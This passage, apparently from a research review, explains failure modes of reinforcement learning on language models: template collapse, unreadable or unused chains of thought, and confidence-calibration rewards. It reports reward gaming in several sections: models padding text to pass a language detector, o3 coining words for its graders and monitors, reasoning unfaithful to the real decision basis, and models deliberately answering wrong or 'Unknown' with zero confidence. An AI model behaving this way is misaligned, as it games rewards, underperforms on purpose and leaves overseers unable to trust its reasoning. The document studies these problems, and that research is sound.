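In the echo trap, the wording itself becomes repetitive, so a developer who tracks entropy has some chance of noticing. Template collapse is harder to notice because the wording stays varied. In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues use a standard identity to separate variety within a prompt from dependence on the prompt:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the model's full context when it starts to reason, including earlier states, actions and reasoning. Z is the reasoning it then writes. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all prompts, and H(Z|X) is the variety that remains among attempts at the same prompt. The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. It is zero if the model reasons in the same way for every prompt.

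An invented example with four equally likely prompts shows the four possible combinations. In each row, each prompt's possible traces are equally likely, and the figures are in bits.

| Regime | What the model writes | Variety within a prompt | Dependence on the prompt | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two traces for each prompt, none shared | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compressed reasoning | One trace for each prompt, none shared | 0 | 2 | 2 |
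| Template collapse | The same eight traces for every prompt | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same single trace for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model moves from diverse reasoning to template collapse, the variety in its reasoning within a prompt rises from 1 bit to 3, which developers could easily mistake for healthy exploration. Total variety across all prompts stays at 3 bits, so measuring it would not reveal the collapse either.

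### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. For example, a training batch with two attempts at each of 64 prompts contains 128 reasoning traces.

1. Place each trace after each of the 64 prompts in turn, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the trace's tokens.
2. For each trace, find the prompt that makes it most probable.
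3. Count how often this is the prompt that actually produced the trace.

Reasoning about the 40-day-old jacket should be far more probable after the jacket page than after a page about a lost parcel, while generic reasoning should be about equally probable after both. If all the traces are generic, the test identifies the right prompt only by chance, which is 1.56 per cent of the time with 64 prompts and 12.5 per cent with eight, the usual batch size in their experiments.

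The test also has continuous versions. One takes the log-probability of a trace given its own prompt, subtracts the logarithm of the trace's average probability across all prompts in the batch, and divides by the trace's length. With P prompts, this score can't exceed log P divided by the length. For 64 prompts, the limit is 0.21 for a 20-token trace and 0.021 for a 200-token trace, so the score can rise just because the reasoning gets shorter. Other versions skip the division by length or rescale the score by its spread within the batch.

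### How similar rewards could cause it

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. For PPO-style advantages without GRPO's division, they prove that

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E[‖s‖²]

Here g(x) is the part of the update that comes from the rewards for prompt x, and ‖g(x)‖ is its size. R is the reward, and s is the change in parameters that would raise an attempt's log-probability fastest. If eight of 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation √Var(R|x) is 0.5. If only one attempt earns 1, it is 0.24, so the limit on ‖g(x)‖ is about half as large, and if all 16 fail, the limit is zero.

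The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they keep changing the model even when it can learn nothing from the rewards. According to Wang and colleagues, these terms apply equally to every prompt and gradually erase the differences in how the model reasons about each one. An entropy bonus could do this by increasing the variety of reasoning within each prompt. If total variety increases by less, then by the identity, mutual information must fall.

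The paper tests part of this account by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance and measuring the size of each contribution to the update. The reward contribution grew steadily with variance, while the contribution from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. However, the paper describes the reward contribution in the lowest-variance group inconsistently, as nearly zero in the text but as substantial and almost useless in the chart's caption.

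GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards could produce large but useless updates. In Sokoban, each action reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose 16 attempts all fail, half after nine actions and half after ten. Their rewards differ by only 0.1, but the division produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had solved the puzzle. Wang and colleagues prove that this division amplifies random noise most on prompts where rewards vary least. With GRPO, such prompts may therefore do damage through large, erratic updates, and the KL and entropy terms needn't be responsible.

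### Warning signs before success falls

When models were trained on all prompts without filtering, the matching score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy within prompts stayed high. Correct formatting did not guarantee that the output depended on the input either, since some runs had almost perfectly formatted output but low matching scores.

Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and filtering. The rank correlation between a measure and task success is 1 if both put the runs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was +0.39 for the best estimate of mutual information and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information was therefore the better predictor of success, but it accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Some of the correlation may also reflect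 filtering, which often raised both mutual information and success.

For more direct evidence, they trained four separate Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts sorted by reward variance.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Estimated dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
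| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This shows that prompts with varied rewards are more useful for training, as we would expect from the bound. It doesn't show that the KL and entropy terms caused the difference, because they were present in all four runs.

The two RAGEN studies and a related paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, share many researchers, so they aren't independent tests of the explanation. RAGEN-2 does cite some outside evidence of the symptom, from 2025 work by Wei, Yang and colleagues on "thought collapse" in agents that work from images.

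### Training on prompts with varied rewards

The proposed remedy is to leave out prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. RAGEN kept only a fixed share of prompts, those whose rewards varied most. In FrozenLake training with PPO, keeping 75 per cent of prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it.

RAGEN-2 ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, so the number kept changes from batch to batch. Suppose the variances for eight prompts are 6, 5, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 15, so the kept prompts must account for at least 13.5. The top three add up to 14, so only those are kept. In one Sokoban experiment, the method kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight. As a model improves, more prompts produce identical rewards on every attempt,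 so the method removes more of them.

The table gives the highest success rate (in per cent) during training, without and with this filter. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Countdown is the number puzzle from earlier.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Maths questions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
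| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

In the paper's 40 comparisons, filtering raised the peak success rate 30 times, lowered it eight times and left it unchanged twice. For the nine text-only combinations of model and algorithm, the average gain was 10.7 points on Sokoban but only 3.2 on mathematics, 1.5 on FrozenLake and 0.5 on Countdown. The largest single gain, from 19.5 to 79.0 per cent, came from a model that saw FrozenLake as images.

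The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 8 points in one of the paper's experiments, 16 in another and about 20 in a third. In one comparison, a simpler change, spreading the attempts over more prompts, worked about as well as filtering. With eight prompts and 16 attempts at each, filtering raised success from 15.6 to 23.6 per cent. Training without a filter on 128 prompts, with one attempt at each, reached the same rate. However, filtering cut the time per training step by 26 to 41 per cent, because fewer attempts went into the update.

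The filter helps less when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards useful data. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the spread before training by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where filtering lowered success by 5 points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold. The filter also fails when luck causes most of the variance. On FrozenLake, its advantage disappeared when the ice made 80 per cent or more of the movement random.

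### Results that don't fit the explanation

When Wang and colleagues added KL or entropy regularisation, the estimates of mutual information stayed stable, while they fell sharply in the baseline run. This suggests that the KL penalty doesn't erase differences between prompts, since a stronger penalty should then make template collapse worse. The penalty compares the model's reasoning about each prompt with the reference model's reasoning about the same prompt, so if the reference model responds to the details of a task, the penalty should help the trained model keep doing so. Wang and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to its reference has similar mutual information.

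Training can also become unstable with no KL penalty. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this in mathematics training and attributed it to small numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

The filtering experiments on Sokoban include more exceptions. The matching score below is from the step where each run had its highest success rate.

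| Prompts used for training | Peak success | Traces matched to their prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those with 90% of the total variance | 38% | 84% |
| The half with the highest variance | 44% | 89% |
| The half with the lowest variance | 29% | 47% |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% |

The most successful agent had the lowest matching score, and the least successful had the highest. Training on only the least varied half of the prompts also worked better than training on all of them, even though, according to the explanation, these prompts cause the problem. In another experiment, the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only the half of the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, while the estimated dependence on the prompt fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

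Filtering by reward variance may therefore work simply because it focuses training on puzzles the agent solves only some of the time. This would improve success whether or not it also kept the reasoning specific.

### When generic reasoning does no harm

A matching score measures whether the reasoning identifies the prompt, not whether it helps. An agent could copy out the positions of the boxes, add some boilerplate and get a perfect score. "Check the walls, then plan the push" might help with every Sokoban puzzle, but the test would count it as a template because it contains nothing specific to any of them. Because the test uses the agent's own probabilities, it may also pick up phrases that the agent repeats from earlier turns, which are part of the context.

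Written reasoning sometimes makes little difference to what an agent does. RAGEN compared agents trained with and without it. When choosing between gambling machines with unfamiliar names, the agent with reasoning succeeded 100 per cent of the time and the one without it 81 per cent. On the puzzle Sokoban, the figures were 21.5 and 20.7 per cent. When the puzzle used different symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, succeeding 26.2 per cent of the time compared with 18.8 per cent. If the text isn't helping the agent choose its moves, replacing it with boilerplate has little effect on performance.

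Shorter reasoning is not good evidence of template collapse either. RAGEN-2 treats it as a symptom, but reasoning got shorter in all eight of the training runs the paper examined, including a Sokoban run with filtering, which is supposed to prevent the collapse. The reasoning may have shrunk in that run because the agent no longer needed as much.

### Tasks without a checkable outcome

In RAGEN-2's main experiments, a program could score the result by checking where the boxes ended up or whether an answer was right. Template collapse can therefore occur without an open-ended objective, when the reward comes from an exact check that doesn't cover the reasoning.

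Filtering would probably be less reliable with a judge model, because the variance of the scores includes the judge's noise. Suppose all the attempts at one essay prompt are equally good, but the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a second prompt, the essays differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The variance is 0.01 for the first prompt and about 0.003 for the second, so the filter would favor the first, where there is nothing to learn. Averaging several gradings of each essay would reduce the noise but not the judge's biases. A judge that scores longer essays higher would still make a prompt look informative whenever the attempts differed in length.

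## When the written reasoning becomes unreadable or unused

An agent that reasons in templates still writes ordinary sentences. Other models trained on final results mix languages, give words private meanings or repeat nonsense. Some write clear reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

An outcome-only reward allows the written reasoning to become unreadable, because a clear chain of thought and a garbled one get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. It also allows the reasoning to go unused, because the model can learn to answer directly from the prompt, which it can still see when it writes its answer.

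A preference model that scores only the reply also misses problems in the written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward that covers only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

Language drift is a change in how the chain of thought is written, such as mixed languages, invented usage or repeated odd words. Vestigial reasoning is text that once accompanied right answers but doesn't help the model reach them. It can be fluent, while some text that looks strange still helps the model. A reader can spot drift, but to find out whether the model uses a passage, they have to remove or edit it and see whether the answers change.

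### Mixed languages

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. DeepSeek trained it from a base model and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tracks language mixing through successive stages of training. The researchers gave each model 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted the responses that switched language, ignoring formulas.

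| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses that switched language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a reward for using one language | 27.1% |

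In the Qwen family, language mixing became rarer after training on preferences and much more common after training with an answer key. People mostly write and prefer replies in one language, so the open-ended objective favoured readable text here. The low figure for R1-Zero contradicts DeepSeek's own account. Li and colleagues suspect they missed some of its mixing because they always took the most probable token.

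They also followed another model through reinforcement learning. Mixing became steadily more common. Mixed responses did better than unmixed responses to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them.

Some of the language switches are useful. In one Chinese response, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The usual Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. When Li and colleagues blocked English words in responses to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Part of that loss may come from the blocking itself, which forces a model to write text it would rarely produce. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam.

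*Logic-RL* (2025) reported the opposite, that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability, based on the rewards that different responses earned. This is a correlation, and it could arise even if mixing did no harm. Li and colleagues report that QwQ sometimes switches language completely when it is stuck, and often fails anyway, which would make mixing accompany failure.

### The cost of rewarding one language

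To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain

The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain with 180 such words out of 200 gets 0.9. This is added to the reward for the answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose mixing languages raises a model's success rate from 60 to 70 per cent but lowers its language reward from 1.0 to 0.8. The average total is then 1.5 with mixing and 1.6 without, so training favours using one language even though the model gets fewer answers right.

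*DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight loss of performance from this reward. Other experiments found larger losses. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), three ways of keeping a model's reasoning in Ukrainian lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 70.9 per cent to between 62 and 64. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained on German problems averaged 61.4 per cent accuracy when it could reason in any language, but it never kept to German. With a consistency reward, it used German 99.9 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 52.0 per cent.

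These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, because they mostly measure the loss from reasoning in a language other than its best one. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed its language reward, accuracy rose and the model answered every question in English, so an English speaker could still follow its reasoning.

Models can also hack a language reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a method that combines a yes-or-no language detector with a score for the reasoning from a stronger judge model. The trained model often wrote poor text full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. In a simpler method without the judge's score, the same kind of detector largely worked.

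### Reasoning left over from training

Training reinforces whatever accompanies success, including things that didn't contribute to it. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are right, and the word "vantage" appears in three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the attempts containing the word have a total advantage of +2, and the word becomes more common. If it later appears equally often in right and wrong attempts, the advantages cancel on average, and training no longer pushes the word to become more or less common.

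Whole chains of thought can become vestigial in the same way. Researchers trained a model to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. When they made the trained model answer without a chain of thought, its accuracy fell only slightly, so it no longer relied much on what it wrote about nationality.

The chain can also become misleading. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative income, a chain that gives the obvious reason that a high income is good leads to the wrong decision and loses reward. Chains that justify the decision in some other way earn more. These chains don't need a hidden code, because the model can apply the rule without writing it down.

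The experiment shows that chains can become vestigial but not how often they do, because the loan rule can be applied in one step, unlike a competition maths problem. Sceptics suspect that vestigial chains are rare when the reward covers only the outcome. A length penalty would probably remove much of the useless text, but it might also push a model towards a compressed style that people find hard to read.

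Fluent reasoning can also be a poor guide to how a model answers everyday questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The contradiction suggests that something other than the written argument determined the answers, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

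### Temperature, entropy and nonsense words

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from February 2026, describes attempts to produce unreadable reasoning on purpose. The researchers trained two small models with GRPO, both of which had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, and a judge model rated how readable their chains of thought were.

The most effective setting was the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If an ordinary token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and a nonsense token 0.1 per cent, a temperature of 1.5 raises the nonsense token to about 1 per cent. Over 200 such choices, the chance of at least one nonsense token rises from 18 to 86 per cent. Some of those attempts will still reach the right answer, and training then reinforces the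 nonsense in them.

In training on school mathematics, a temperature of 1.5 with a small entropy bonus filled the reasoning chains with more and more odd words, while accuracy held steady or rose. Separate runs settled on some of the same words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". Little or no nonsense appeared without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3. In longer training on a larger and harder set of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced nonsense even without the bonus. The experiments on entropy collapse found that an entropy bonus can reduce overconfidence, but a developer who adds one for that purpose should also check the chains for nonsense.

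The steps needed to solve each problem stayed readable between the odd words, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore those words. This isn't certain, because the researchers didn't delete the words and measure accuracy. High temperatures also damaged the final answers, and companies' models are far larger than the one tested.

Tight length limits didn't produce a useful shorthand. With a target of 50 tokens for every problem, the model mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its text to reach exactly 50 tokens. Gradually tightening the limit shortened responses to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent. Rewarding distance from the reference model often led to correct reasoning followed by hundreds of punctuation marks.

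A commenter described the reverse problem with a small Qwen model trained on prediction markets. Its chains of thought were getting shorter, so the commenter penalised it for straying too far from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens with plenty of leeway produced normal text, 1,000 produced strange prose, and 1,600 produced complete gibberish. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote, but it is plausible that a model would pad its reasoning when it has to write more than it can use.

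### How readable R1 really was

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports unreadable reasoning in several open models. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the chains were. The average rating was 4.30 for R1, 4.59 for R1-Zero and 3.78 for QwQ. Jose also deleted the unreadable parts of some of R1's chains and had it answer from what was left. Accuracy was much lower, which suggests that the model was using the unreadable text. However, R1 doesn't normally continue from chains with pieces missing, and that alone could lower accuracy.

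The ratings for R1 depended on which company ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code and a different host.

| Host | Average illegibility | Chains rated 7 or more | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

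On the questions where Targon's chains were least readable, Targon got 78 per cent wrong and Novita got 48 per cent wrong. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the host that produced it should have done better. A fault in how Targon ran the model explains both the gibberish and the errors.

Jose called the replication "pretty convincing" and accepted that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims. He still thinks unreadable text helps models somewhat, even if clearer reasoning would help more. When he drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions, readability barely correlated with accuracy overall. In a later test, QwQ continued from ready-made reasoning chains and was right more often after the less readable ones, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

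The ratings are also uncertain. Others told Jose that the judge had marked some chains as illegible when they were only hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes the limits of judge models and the difficulty of reproducing the behaviour in open models at all.

### Where o3's odd words came from

The strangest published chains of thought come from OpenAI's o3. One includes "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that the word "marinade" is 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text.

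1a3orn lists six possible causes, several of which predict different results if someone removes the odd words. Accuracy should fall a lot if the words belong to a more efficient language, somewhat if a burst of nonsense helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought, and little or not at all if the words are leftovers. If the language simply drifted, penalising odd text should not hurt performance. Language rewards have reduced performance, which is evidence against pure drift, though that evidence concerns the choice between human languages rather than strings like o3's.

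The best evidence for outcome pressure comes from o3's training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During this stretch, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was grading or monitoring the model. Finding the shift took extensive manual reading because each word looks normal by itself. The model also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for various things related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

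Another developer, Meta, saw outright gibberish increase while training a coding model. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later, especially in long software tasks, when some attempts containing it succeed. Meta stopped the increase by rejecting every attempt that contained a rare token the model had given a probability below about one in a million. The training rewarded results that a program could check, so gibberish doesn't require an open-ended objective.

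The argument for blaming safety training rests on the repeated words in o3's reasoning. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who has seen o3's reasoning at several stages of training. He thinks the most likely cause is the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies. Before safety training, he says, the chains of thought didn't have the same extreme repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions". OpenAI confirms that its o-series models went through both large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and deliberative alignment, so examining the finished model can't separate their effects.

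The two explanations are compatible if outcome training changed what words meant and safety training added the repetition. Schoen holds roughly this view. He also co-wrote OpenAI's post, so the evidence for both explanations comes largely from him. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of o3 with and without the safety training.

Sceptics answer that other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary chains of thought, which suggests that the cause is specific to OpenAI's training. Schoen replies that those companies may have trained the chains to be readable, directly or by accident. Anthropic's models write unusually clear reasoning, but the company accidentally let the grader see the chain in some training episodes. Since developers rarely disclose such details, a readable chain is weak evidence for either side. Among OpenAI's later models, forum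 commenters describe GPT-5's reasoning as closer to ordinary prose than o3's, but one reports that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote non-Latin syllables in the middle of words.

Oddly worded chains of thought can still be informative. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* notes that o3 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a comparison of how well an observer can monitor a model through its reasoning, even though Sonnet's chains are much cleaner.

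## Rewards that score stated confidence

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how sure it is, because training on final answers can make that reasoning unreadable or leave it unused. A developer can instead have the model end each response with the probability that its answer is right, and base the reward on both the answer and that probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

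c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The first term is the usual reward from an answer key, and the second subtracts the Brier score. An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 either way.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

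p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which lowers the reward unless q equals p. A model therefore maximises its average reward by stating its true chance of being right, and it then receives p² on average. At p = 0.7, a model that states 70 per cent averages 0.49, while one that states 100 per cent averages 0.40.

Accuracy still matters, because the expected reward, p², grows with p. The Brier score alone wouldn't ensure this, since a model could claim that a footbridge opened in the year 3000, state zero confidence, and avoid any penalty. Under RLCR that answer earns 0, while a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right, stated with 20 per cent confidence, earns 0.04 on average. The model therefore has a reason both to guess and to tell the user that it is guessing.

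The incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.17. With an ordinary 1/0 reward, either improvement would add 0.1.

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to a reward for correctness can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model that states confidence q receives 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If its answer has an even chance of being right and it honestly states 50 per cent confidence, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would receive a higher reward, 0, for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

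Damani and colleagues prove how large the bonus for a right answer must be to prevent this. At any stated confidence q, the bonus must be at least the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. With the Brier score, that difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. With the log score, it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

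### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They left out the division by the standard deviation, which had caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments. Their main dataset was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed.

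The RLCR model wrote its answer, then a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, then its confidence. A comparison model received the ordinary RLVR reward for right answers, and the researchers asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The other six datasets in the table contain questions on general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics.

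| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with the classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and raised it on the other datasets. Both results fit a model that always states nearly 100 per cent confidence, because the ECE of such a model roughly equals its error rate. The RLVR model's error rate was 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent on the other datasets. Its ECE fell on HotpotQA because it got more answers right, not because it stated lower confidence. A developer who measured calibration only on the training task would have concluded that RLVR had improved it.

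On HotpotQA, RLCR lost about a point of accuracy and removed nearly all the calibration error. Much of that improvement came from lowering confidence overall. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated 62.1 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. RLCR could therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but far from perfectly.

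An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still high. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers per question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, so the model was placing too much confidence in contradictory answers.

The researchers repeated the training on 15,000 mathematics problems. The RLCR model answered 72.7 per cent of mathematics questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.10, and the RLVR model answered 72.9 per cent correctly, with an ECE of 0.26. Here the separate classifier matched RLCR on ECE and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but it requires running a second large model.

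The model's analyses of its mathematical answers were mostly generic, much like the templates that agents write, and rarely mentioned a specific step. Damani and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The AUC rose to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

The reward mattered more for calibration than the analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When the RLVR model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

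### Rewards that encourage giving up

Small changes to RLCR's formula can give a model a reason to answer wrong on purpose. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to improve calibration, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence gets an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so on those questions the model gets a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

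In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy at each difficulty level on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | When giving up earns more | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
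| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | Below a 50% chance | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus plus log score | Below a 65% chance | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score without a bonus | Unless certain | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, models rewarded this way sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

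The formula doesn't predict when a model will discover this strategy. On DeepMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. On another mathematics set, BigMath, it did hardly any harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

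Giving the log score less weight can make it safer. With about a fifth of the weight, it did not cause the model to lose accuracy by giving up. In theory, this version is safe as long as the model's stated confidence stays above about 0.5 per cent, so a developer could also forbid lower values.

Rewards that never favour giving up still differ in which mistakes they penalise most. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true chance of being right is 70 per cent, stating either 90 or 50 per cent lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Under this reward, stating 90 per cent lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50 per cent lowers it by 0.05. As expected, models trained with rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended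 to be less overconfident.

However, accuracy on medium DeepMath problems was only 22.6 per cent with the cautious reward, compared with 39.4 per cent when only right answers counted. This can't be because giving up was the best strategy, since the reward never favours it. The reason may be that the reward gives little incentive to try. An answer that honestly states a 40 per cent chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 under the cautious reward, 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the ordinary reward. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result shows that training may not reach the optimum even when the reward has the right one.

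### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that there is a basic conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. It proves that the updates for these two goals point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right.

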